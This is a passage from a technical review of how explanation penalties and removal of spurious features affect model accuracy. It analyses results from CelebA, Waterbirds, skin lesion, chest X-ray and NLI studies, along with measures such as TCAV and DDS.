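A penalty moves the model gradually between these two solutions. If it adds λ times the squared weight of s to the sum of squares, that weight becomes 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 2, the errors for the two groups are 1 and 9. Raising λ steadily lowers the error for one group and raises it for the other, although the model fits the training data perfectly at every λ.

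The general result compares the true weights of the label and the shortcut in directions that the training data do not cover. Let A measure how well these weights agree there, taking into account how much the test group varies in each direction. Let B measure the size of the shortcut's weights in the same way. If the model gives the shortcut a weight of w, using it changes the squared error by:

w²B − 2wA

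Removing the shortcut hurts a group when this quantity is negative. It is negative when w is not too large and the shortcut and the label are related in the same way in the unseen directions as in the training data.

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the dataset is balanced. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the label is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with labels 1 and 0. Both have s = 1, so s doesn't help distinguish them, but the model still gives s a weight of 1/3 because this allows smaller weights overall.

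On the test examples (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), removing the shortcut lowers the mean squared error from 0.94 to 0.50. On (0, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, −1, 1, −4), removing it raises the error from 0 to 1. Both test sets have the same labels and shortcut values as the training set. The results differ because the useful features differ, and balancing the label against the shortcut doesn't control those features.

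Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In an example with two shortcuts, the model gives each a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

### Which groups lose, and what self-training recovers

Khani and Liang tested these ideas on real data by training a small network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. They also gave the network a yes-or-no input for earrings. According to the Stanford AI Lab, celebrities with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. The table shows accuracy with and without the earrings input, and after the self-training described below.

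| Group | Share of the data | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Overall accuracy | | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Average group accuracy | | 73.3% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

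Removing the earrings feature lowered accuracy for the two groups that follow the stereotype and raised it for the two that don't. Overall accuracy fell by 1 point, but average group accuracy rose by more than 4 points. Part of the overall drop must occur because earrings still predict lipstick in the test data, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limited data.

The self-training method starts with the model that uses the spurious feature s. This model labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a new model without s as an input then trains on both the original labels and the new ones. In the linear theory, if there are more unlabelled examples than features, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, even though it doesn't use s.

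Self-training preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its accuracy. In the three-feature example, it would produce the weights (2, 2, −2), including the wrong weight for z₃. The new model may learn to reconstruct the shortcut from the other features. An image network, for example, could recognise earrings in the photograph instead of reading them from a separate input.

In the CelebA experiment, self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost point of accuracy without bringing back the large gaps between groups, a better result than the linear theory predicted. More labelled data also helped. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was a shortcut for predicting the first, the accuracy gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

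The Stanford AI Lab recommends a different remedy for each cause of lower accuracy. If the useful features are noisy, developers should collect more informative ones, such as sharper images. If removal damages useful features, developers need a more precise removal method. If the training data leave too much undetermined, developers need more varied data.

### Features that are partly needed

Accuracy sometimes falls because the model needed the removed feature to predict correctly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. Replacing Spielberg's name with another director's in a film review should not change whether the review is positive, so the name is irrelevant. Negation is necessary in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it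 or does neither, because deleting the word "not" can change the right answer.

Negation is still a shortcut in these datasets, partly because the crowd workers who wrote the examples often created contradictions by negating the first sentence. A model should not predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears, but it can't do the task properly if it ignores the word.

Joshi and colleagues define the distinction with two probabilities:

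- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the label.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient to determine the label. This definition is very broad, because context can alter the effect of almost any word. Both the director's name and "not" have low sufficiency, but "not" has high necessity.

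Removing a necessary feature can reduce accuracy to chance, as an artificial task shows. The label is 1 if the first two symbols of a sequence match, but it flips if the symbol 2 appears anywhere. If the symbol 2 appears in half of the sequences, whether or not the first two symbols match, a model that ignores it can do no better than guessing. No value of λ could make a model both accurate and insensitive to that symbol.

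Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in the language model RoBERTa-large. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added to the text. The necessary one was word overlap between the two sentences, since changing a shared word often changes the answer. They erased each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly deleting directions that predicted it. Erasing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop on examples with high overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first.

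Balanced training data also had different effects for the two features. A model trained only on examples with exclamation marks did about as well on examples without them, but one trained only on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. The low-overlap examples often required different knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold.

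Removing a feature can lower measured accuracy on real datasets because some correct labels depend on it and other labels are biased. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a neutral token in a collection of online comments. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40 points. Self-training recovered only about half of the overall loss. Khani and Liang found that some comments were toxic towards one group but would not have been towards another, so the identity term was needed to judge them. They also found harmless comments that annotators had labelled as toxic, so part of the measured loss came from the model no longer reproducing those errors.

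Even names can be hard to classify as irrelevant. In 2026 experiments that used actors' names as shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues found that they had to calibrate the strength of the penalty carefully because the names carried meaning of their own.

If a feature is necessary, an explanation penalty would have to discourage the model from relying on it alone while still letting the model use it in combination with other features. A penalty mask over every "not" discourages both uses. Contextual decomposition might separate them, because it can score a word apart from its combinations with other words. Rieger and colleagues used it this way to score single pixels in coloured digits.

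Testing whether such a penalty has worked is also harder. Deleting "not" and checking that the prediction stays the same would reward a model for ignoring negation. The usual alternative is to collect examples that share the feature but have different labels, but the result depends on which examples the researchers choose. On sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on examples from its own benchmark but 56.2% on a specially written test set. The special set included constructions rare in training, such as the passive voice, so the lower score did not measure only reliance on word overlap.

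## What happens to accuracy as the penalty rises?

In most experiments, adding a penalty raises shifted accuracy by much more than it lowers clean accuracy. As the penalty weight λ keeps rising, shifted accuracy peaks and then falls. The drop in clean accuracy ranges from nothing to more than 5 points.

### Accuracy with and without a concept penalty

In 2023, Dreyer and colleagues measured both accuracies for RR-ClArC, their penalty on a concept direction, on four datasets and three networks. They fine-tuned every network for 10 epochs, with or without the penalty, and chose λ on validation data. Every image in the shifted test sets contains the confounder.

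| Dataset and confounder | Network | Clean accuracy, without → with penalty | Shifted accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, timestamp | VGG-16 | 68.7% → 68.5% | 43.5% → 62.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 66.7% → 66.5% | 52.9% → 64.0% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% → 73.9% | 53.2% → 70.8% |
| Bone Age X-rays, brightness | VGG-16 | 78.8% → 78.8% | 49.8% → 77.7% |
| | ResNet-18 | 75.1% → 71.1% | 46.3% → 74.2% |
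| | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% → 77.6% | 44.3% → 70.3% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), hidden message | VGG-16 | 76.2% → 74.3% | 34.9% → 57.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 81.8% → 78.5% | 56.8% → 71.2% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% → 78.7% | 62.9% → 75.6% |
| CelebA, collar | VGG-16 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 82.8% → 92.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 96.8% → 95.8% | 58.3% → 75.3% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6% → 92.0% | 58.3% → 77.6% |

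On average over the 12 cases, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points and shifted accuracy rose by 18.7.

Clean images don't contain the artefact, so ignoring it doesn't lower a network's accuracy on them. The unpenalised networks also had the same amount of fine-tuning. A real fall in clean accuracy therefore means that the penalty changed how the network uses other features. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss because the confounder's direction can overlap with useful ones. They add that clean accuracy could rise if the network found better features, but it didn't in any of these cases.

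The paper concludes that the penalty does not significantly harm clean accuracy. This fits the ImageNet results, where the changes are much smaller than the standard error of 0.7 points. But the 5.5-point drop on skin lesions with EfficientNet-B0 is about five times its standard error. The 4.6-point drop on CelebA is less certain, because both accuracies have standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

On skin lesions, the networks that lost more clean accuracy ended with a smaller gap between clean and shifted accuracy. VGG-16 lost 1.9 points, and its shifted accuracy remained 17 points below its clean accuracy. ResNet-18 lost 3.3 points and had a remaining gap of 7 points, while EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points and had a gap of 3. A small loss can therefore mean that the penalty removed only part of the shortcut, but not always. On the X-rays, VGG-16 lost no clean accuracy and had a remaining gap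 of about 1 point.

The input-gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy less than RR-ClArC did, but it also raised shifted accuracy much less. Over the same 12 cases, it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points and raised shifted accuracy by 7.1. It gained about 12 points of shifted accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with about 10 for RR-ClArC.

Pahde and colleagues got similar results in 2025 when they used RR-ClArC with a pattern CAV to correct VGG-16 on the X-rays.

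### The turning point

Each row of the table shows a single value of λ. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values, up to 10¹². On VGG-16, shifted accuracy rose with λ up to a turning point and then fell. For this network they selected 10⁸ for the X-rays and 5 × 10⁸ for both skin lesions and CelebA, values that probably lie near the turning point. The search extended more than three orders of magnitude past the selected values.

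Attribution to the confounder was lowest near the turning point. At higher values of λ, the heatmaps for the X-rays and skin lesions no longer made sense, which suggests that the network had lost useful features as well as the shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to concept directions that are slightly wrong or overlap with useful features. The misaligned penalty in the linear example has a turning point for the same reason.

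The effect of λ also depends on how long the network trains. With a weak penalty, the network needed more epochs to settle, while a stronger one took effect within a single epoch. With a very strong penalty, accuracy kept falling as training continued. Stopping training early can therefore make a small λ look ineffective and a very large λ look safer than it is.

### Accuracy against localisation

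Rao, Böhle and colleagues measured a different trade-off, between classification and localisation, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023). They used two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, in which one image can contain several kinds of object. A box around each object marked where the attribution should fall. They measured classification by the F1 score and localisation by the share of positive attribution that fell inside the box.

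They compared four explanation penalties:

- The Energy loss rewards a high share of positive attribution inside the box.
- The L1 loss pushes the attribution towards 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 everywhere outside it.
- The per-pixel cross-entropy loss rewards attribution inside the box but does not directly penalise it outside.
- A generalised version of Ross and colleagues' loss penalises squared attributions outside the box.

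For each penalty, the network was trained with three values of λ (0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 for the Energy loss) and evaluated after every epoch. Only the models on the Pareto front were kept, meaning those that no other model equalled or beat on every measure. This shows how much classification performance falls as localisation improves, without requiring a single best λ.

Overall, better localisation came with a lower F1 score. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off on both collections. It worked particularly well on B-cos networks, whose predictions can be broken down exactly into contributions from each pixel. One B-cos network placed 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 placed 55.8% there, with an F1 score of 69.0%, and lost much more of its original F1 score.

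The trade-off didn't always occur. On another type of network, one setting improved localisation by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4. With boxes on only 25 training images, the Energy loss improved localisation by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by just 0.3.

Rao and colleagues attribute the usual drop in F1 score to the similarity between the training and test photographs. If people often appear beside bicycles in both, a person is useful evidence that a bicycle is present, and the penalty discourages the network from using that evidence. The F1 score here measures in-distribution performance, so the drop does not show that the network became worse at recognising the bicycle itself.

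Enlarging the training boxes by up to half barely affected results with the Energy loss but worsened them with the L1 loss. The Energy loss lets the network use any part of the box, whereas the L1 loss pushes it to use everything inside. In the R4 experiments, enlarged masks did the most harm because the masks marked irrelevant pixels, and enlarging them penalised more of the object. Enlarging a box around the object has the opposite effect, since it penalises less of the image.

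### Waterbirds with no exceptions

Rao and colleagues also tested the penalties on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. They drew boxes on 1% of the training images and used a single λ of 0.05. Their validation set also contained only matching backgrounds, so they could not tune the penalty on birds with mismatched ones. The table includes results from the supplement to their paper.

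| Network and penalty | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 99.4% | 96.5% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, Energy | 99.2% | 96.6% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, L1 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50, none | 99.4% | 97.7% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, Energy at the last layer | 99.5% | 97.0% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

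In-distribution accuracy, measured on birds with matching backgrounds, changed by no more than 1 point in any experiment. One reason is that either the bird or the background alone was enough to fit all the training labels, so using the bird did not make them harder to fit. Another is that the correction was far from complete. Even the best network misclassified about 40% of the birds on the wrong background.

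The paper's headline result for the B-cos network is a rise in worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. However, the paper always reports waterbirds on land as the worst group, and this network did worse on landbirds on water. The lowest of the four group accuracies rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. By the same measure, the L1 loss had almost no effect on this network. The ordinary ResNet-50 improved much more, from 39.6% to 56.1%.

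The penalties were less reliable when the researchers reversed the task, training the networks to recognise the background and ignore the bird. The Energy loss raised the B-cos network's overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, but the L1 loss, applied to the ordinary ResNet-50's input, lowered the ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 78.1% to 73.7%.

### Penalising overlap between two heatmaps

The method in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) needs no masks or boxes. Medina and colleagues train two networks at the same time. On Waterbirds, one predicts the type of bird and the other predicts the background. The program makes a heatmap for each network and penalises the overlap between them:

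loss = label loss + λ_c × confounder loss + λ_sim × similarity of the two heatmaps

The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps in a network's last convolutional block. The program multiplies each map by the average gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that map, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. It then rescales each heatmap to between 0 and 1. Treating the gradients as constants during training avoids second derivatives, but running two networks still roughly doubles the training time.

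If the heatmaps of the bird network and the background network both highlight the water, their overlap is large and the penalty pushes them apart. But the penalty trains both networks, so the overlap can also shrink because the background network's heatmap moves off the water. A small overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that the bird network has stopped using the water.

Medina and colleagues tested 11 ways to measure the similarity and kept five. The table shows results for two, one based on the mean absolute difference between the heatmaps and one on their cosine similarity. It also includes GroupDRO, which doesn't use explanations and instead trains the network to reduce the highest loss of any group. Each cell gives accuracy over the whole test set, followed by worst-group accuracy.

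| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy one-to-one | Spawrious, hard many-to-many | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9% / 23.7% | 91.0% / 84.1% | 77.4% / 54.9% | 95.6% / 39.6% |
| GroupDRO | 90.5% / 86.0% | 95.1% / 90.3% | 77.7% / 54.4% | 91.9% / 84.1% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 89.6% / 87.5% | 94.3% / 88.1% | 82.2% / 66.3% | 90.8% / 82.6% |
| eX2L, cosine | 90.9% / 85.7% | 94.0% / 87.7% | 81.4% / 64.3% | 91.2% / 84.1% |

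Medina and colleagues argue from these results that interpretability can make a model more robust rather than hurting its performance. eX2L's gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds are very large. But ordinary training sampled examples at random, while eX2L sampled equally from every combination of label and confounder. Balanced sampling weakens the shortcut even without a penalty, because the background no longer predicts the bird in the training batches.

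In the paper's sampling experiment, the 11 versions of eX2L had worst-group accuracies between 16% and 53% on Waterbirds validation data with random sampling, and between 80% and 86% with balanced sampling. On coloured digits, the ranges were 0% to 22% with random sampling and 55% to 68% with balanced sampling. So the penalty did not work well without balanced sampling. The experiments don't include ordinary training with balanced sampling, so they don't show what the penalty adds to balanced sampling.

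GroupDRO is the fairest available comparison because it also used balanced sampling. On Waterbirds, the absolute-difference version of eX2L was 1.5 points more accurate than GroupDRO on the worst group but 0.9 points less accurate overall. On the easy Spawrious task, it was worse than GroupDRO on both measures. On CelebA, the cosine version tied with GroupDRO on worst-group accuracy and was 0.8 points less accurate overall.

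The strongest evidence for eX2L comes from the hard Spawrious task, where its worst-group accuracy was 11.9 points higher than GroupDRO's. The size of this lead is uncertain, because eX2L's result comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The lead also depends on which similarity measure eX2L uses. Three of the five versions did worse than GroupDRO on this task, and the five averaged 53.8%, slightly below GroupDRO's 54.4%. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, eX2L led GroupDRO by only 2.8 points.

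The CelebA results also contradict a general claim that there is no trade-off. The cosine version of eX2L raised worst-group accuracy by 44.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 4.4. GroupDRO, which has no explanation penalty, lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points, so most of the drop is not specific to explanation penalties. Ordinary training scored 95.6% overall but only 39.6% in its worst group, so that group must be a small part of the test set. Using the shortcut therefore still helps overall accuracy to some extent.

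Medina and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the absolute-difference version on CelebA to the position of the features. Hair colour and gender both involve the area around the head, so a strict penalty on overlap also discourages the network from using the hair. They tried values of λ_c and λ_sim between 0.1 and 100 but did not report accuracy at each value, so their experiments don't show how strong the penalty can be before it reduces accuracy.

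### Sweeps on text, photographs and chest X-rays

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied λ for a BERT language model that labels news sentences as biased or unbiased. Experts had highlighted the words that made a sentence biased. The penalty was the mean squared difference between these highlights and the model's attention, the weights that control how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the sentence.

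Of the eight values tested for the penalty weight λ, from 0 to 5, those between 0.2 and 0.7 improved both the F1 score and the agreement with the experts, while those of 1.5 and above lowered both. At λ = 5, the F1 score was more than 5 points lower than without the penalty. The validation set had only about 400 sentences, so the small improvements could be due to chance, but the 5-point drop is less likely to be.

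A stronger penalty was meant to increase agreement with the experts but lowered it, possibly because the penalty and the test measured different things. The penalty penalized the squared difference between the model's attention values and targets of 1 on highlighted words and 0 elsewhere, while the test measured only whether highlighted words ranked above the others. A model could reduce the squared difference by giving nearly all words very low attention, without ranking the highlighted words any higher.

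For photographs, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* varied the penalty weight λ from 0 to 1 in a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The penalty encourages the network to use the same parts of an object when the image is flipped. Accuracy fell from 93.60% at λ = 0 to 92.82% at λ = 1. At λ = 0.10, the localisation score had risen from 0.824 to 0.891, while accuracy had fallen by less than 0.3 points. Much of the improvement in the explanations therefore came before most of the loss in accuracy.

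Neither experiment had a known confounder or test data in which a confounder was no longer linked to the label. The experiments therefore show how accuracy on ordinary data changes as the penalty rises, but not whether the network relied less on a shortcut.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It trains a detector to find shortcuts in a network's internal representations, then penalises the network for relying on them. The researchers compared λ values of 0, 1, 10 and 50 on chest X-rays. Setting λ to 0 turned the penalty off, but among the other values a larger λ meant a weaker penalty, the opposite of the usual convention. The network did worst without the penalty and best at a balanced value of λ.

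The method also helped when the detector was random rather than trained to find shortcuts. Part of the benefit may therefore come from restraining the network in general, as with weight decay in the Decoy MNIST experiments. A rise in accuracy after adding a penalty does not by itself show that the penalty acted on the intended feature.

### When is the cost in clean accuracy small?

Accuracy fell least for the ImageNet timestamp, by 0.2 points or less on all three networks. The timestamp covers a small area and was linked to only one of 1,000 classes, so most predictions depended little on it.

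Correcting for the hidden message in the skin lesion images lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 3.6 points over the three networks. The message changes pixels across the whole image, but correcting for a confounder that covers the whole image doesn't always lower accuracy. VGG-16 lost no accuracy on the X-rays when corrected for brightness.

An accurate concept direction also helps preserve accuracy. When Pahde and colleagues compared concept activation vectors (CAVs) for VGG-16 on the same X-rays, only the pattern CAV preserved clean accuracy.

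The loss of accuracy also depends on the network. Averaged over the four datasets, RR-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points on VGG-16, 2.1 on ResNet-18 and 2.7 on EfficientNet-B0. One possible reason is that VGG-16 has more layers for RR-ClArC to retrain, which gives it more ways to recombine the remaining features.

Clean accuracy is most likely to be preserved when the confounder is separate from the useful features, the mask or concept direction is accurate, the retrained layers can use other evidence, and the penalty λ stays below the turning point. A large loss is more likely when the confounder overlaps with useful features, the direction is wrong, or λ is far above that point.

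## Does reliance on the confounder fall when the explanations improve?

An explanation penalty acts directly on the explanations, so they usually improve. The network's reliance on the confounder may fall with them, fall much less, or stay the same. In a 2026 comparison, Dembinsky and colleagues found that attribution penalties increased the average share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy under distribution shift by at most 1.6 points.

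### Measuring explanations and behaviour

| Quantity | A way to measure it | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Share of the attribution that falls on the object | High |
| Confounder relevance | Share of the attribution that falls on the confounder, or sensitivity along its direction | Low |
| Fidelity | How soon the prediction changes when a program deletes the highest-scoring pixels | Soon |
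| Behavioural reliance | Accuracy on images that contain only the confounder | No better than guessing |

Dembinsky and colleagues measure plausibility mainly by importance mass, the share of an image's absolute attribution that falls inside the object's outline. Suppose 50% of the attribution falls on the object, 10% on a coloured patch and 40% on the rest of the background. If a penalty moves 30 points from the rest of the background to the object, plausibility rises from 50% to 80%, but the patch still has 10% of the attribution, so confounder relevance has not changed.

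In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) measured confounder relevance by drawing a rectangle where neckties usually appear in CelebA photographs and calculating the share of relevance inside it. Their formula adds the scores without taking absolute values, so positive and negative scores inside the rectangle can cancel out.

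Fidelity tests delete pixels and check the prediction. The one that Dembinsky and colleagues use, the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), deletes 5% of the pixels at a time, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order:

DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after i deletions of the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for the lowest-scoring pixels. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps.

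The most direct behavioural test removes the object and keeps only the confounder. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with their cFMNIST images of clothing. They put the patch on a plain background, blanked out the clothing but kept the background photograph, or applied the colour cast to a plain image. The cue always matches the label in these images, so a network that has learned the shortcut perfectly could score 100%, while one that ignores it would score about 10%.

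### TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes

For concept directions, a common measure is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). For each image in a class, a program calculates g·h, the rate at which the class score changes along the concept direction h. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of images with g·h > 0) / (number of images)

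A score near 1 means the concept usually raises the class score, and a score near 0 means it usually lowers it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, so 0.5 is the target for a network that should ignore the confounder.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of g·h. Suppose g·h is 2 for every image before a correction and 0.01 afterwards. The squared penalty falls by a factor of 40,000, but TCAV is 1 both times. TCAV can also understate reliance. If g·h is 5 for half of the images and −5 for the other half, TCAV is 0.5, although the confounder strongly affects every prediction.

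*α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the score also jumps at zero. If a penalty made every rate exactly zero, TCAV would be 0 because no rate would be positive. A network in which the confounder always counts against the class would get the same score. The average size of g·h would avoid both problems, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* mentions that a measure could include the size.

TCAV's accuracy also depends on the direction of the CAV. Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, so the original method trains several CAVs and tests whether their scores differ consistently from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues examined networks for which the concepts were the only valid features, so the scores should have been far from 0.5. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from classifier weights understated the networks' dependence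 on the concepts.

### Early evidence from chest X-rays

In 2019, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* whether better heatmaps and better predictions go together. The two went together on synthetic images of crosses, where the confounder was a box in one corner, but the result was different on two sets of chest X-rays.

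One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two hospitals, and the test data reversed this. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the direction the X-rays passed through the patient, front to back or back to front. The researchers masked the edges of the heart images and everything outside the boxes doctors had drawn on the pneumonia images.

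The table gives the AUC on the reversed test data (0.5 is chance) and the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the relevant region (from 0 to 1). GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores with respect to pixels outside the relevant region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside that region and penalises the resulting change in the network's internal activations.

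| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Training on shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap, but training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC without improving the overlap.

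The masks may explain part of this. A hospital's equipment or the direction of the X-rays affects the whole image, including the heart and lungs, so a network can still use the confounder even when its heatmap lies entirely inside the relevant region. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not stop a network from using confounders inside the mask. They also warn that the datasets were small and the shifts large.

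### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

The 2026 experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues separate these cases by using the same clothing images with three kinds of shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on every version of cFMNIST, including the one without a shortcut. They compared four additions to the ordinary loss:

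- Sufficiency also trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the clothing.
- Uncertainty covers the clothing and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.
- Invariance penalises the share of the attribution that falls outside the clothing.
- Alignment penalises any difference in pattern between the attribution map and the outline of the clothing, measured as one minus their cosine similarity.

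Invariance and Alignment penalize explanations using the input gradient, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the same outlines to make new training images. For each loss, the researchers tried λ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with five training runs per value and ten with no added loss, and reported the medians. They also combined all four losses, following an earlier method called VisFIS.

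Sufficiency improved behaviour the most, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best on patches and on backgrounds that were strongly linked to the class. A copy that shows only the clothing contains neither, so the network has to learn the clothing to classify it. A colour cast also tints the clothing, so the copy still contains the shortcut, and Sufficiency's gains were smaller and less consistent. Invariance and Alignment compared better with Sufficiency on colour casts, but their gains were still small.

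None of the losses helped noticeably when there was no shortcut, and they helped little when the link was weak. Combining all four did not give the sum of their separate benefits, and it often lowered in-distribution accuracy by a relatively large amount. The transformer showed the same overall pattern but had less room to improve because it started out more accurate.

On the images that contained only clothing or only the shortcut, Sufficiency also gave the most reliable shift towards the clothing. This is partly expected because Sufficiency's extra training images are made the same way as the clothing-only test images. Its higher shifted accuracy is better evidence that the model's behaviour changed. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut-only images, but it often lowered accuracy on the clothing-only images too.

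The reported gains in accuracy are probably somewhat too high. In the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by its accuracy on the shifted test split and then reported the gain on that same split, although their appendix describes tuning on validation data. The best of the five settings probably scored well partly by chance, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

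The penalties may also have been too weak to change behaviour much. The Invariance loss typically ranged from the size of the classification loss down to a hundredth of it, especially on the transformer, and λ never exceeded 1. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this range of λ sufficient because small values already changed the explanations and larger ones added little. But a stronger penalty might still have changed the models' behaviour, even if it had little further effect on the explanations.

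### Fidelity can fall after a correction

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the explanations became more faithful when a network relied more on the clothing. In several cases, the explanations became less faithful. For example, when backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency raised the ResNet's shifted accuracy and its preference for the clothing, but DDS fell for all six explanation methods.

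The same thing happened when the ResNet was trained with all four losses and the patches matched the class 95% of the time. Shifted accuracy rose, the network became better at classifying the clothing alone and worse at classifying the patch alone, and the heatmaps moved towards the clothing. The correction had worked by all of these measures, but DDS fell across the explanation methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps changed more than the network's behaviour did. The original heatmaps were faithful because they highlighted the patch the network was using. The new ones highlighted the clothing, while the network remained partly sensitive to the patch.

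DDS can also fall because the network uses more of the image. Suppose there are 20 deletion steps. A network that uses only a small patch changes its prediction at the first step when the patch is deleted first, and at the last step when the patch is deleted last, which gives a DDS of 5.5. A network that uses the clothing might keep its prediction until the fourth step in one order and the eighteenth in the other, because part of a shirt is still recognisable. Its DDS would be 2.9, even if its heatmap ranked the pixels as well as possible. A lower score after a correction therefore does not prove that the explanations have become misleading.

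### A penalty on one explanation method can leave others unchanged

The gains in plausibility also depended on the heatmap method. The penalties used input gradients, and heatmaps from input gradients and two closely related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, improved in similar ways. The improvements were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, which hides parts of the image, and for LIME and SHAP, which hide many combinations of regions and fit a simple model to the resulting predictions.

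Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, had found the same problem on Decoy MNIST. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of pixels in the grey square whose positive attribution exceeds a threshold. The table shows this score and the shifted accuracy for four explanation methods.

| Training | Shifted accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
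|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.9% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 |
| Input-gradient and Grad-CAM penalties | 98.1% | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 |
| All three penalties | 98.3% | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
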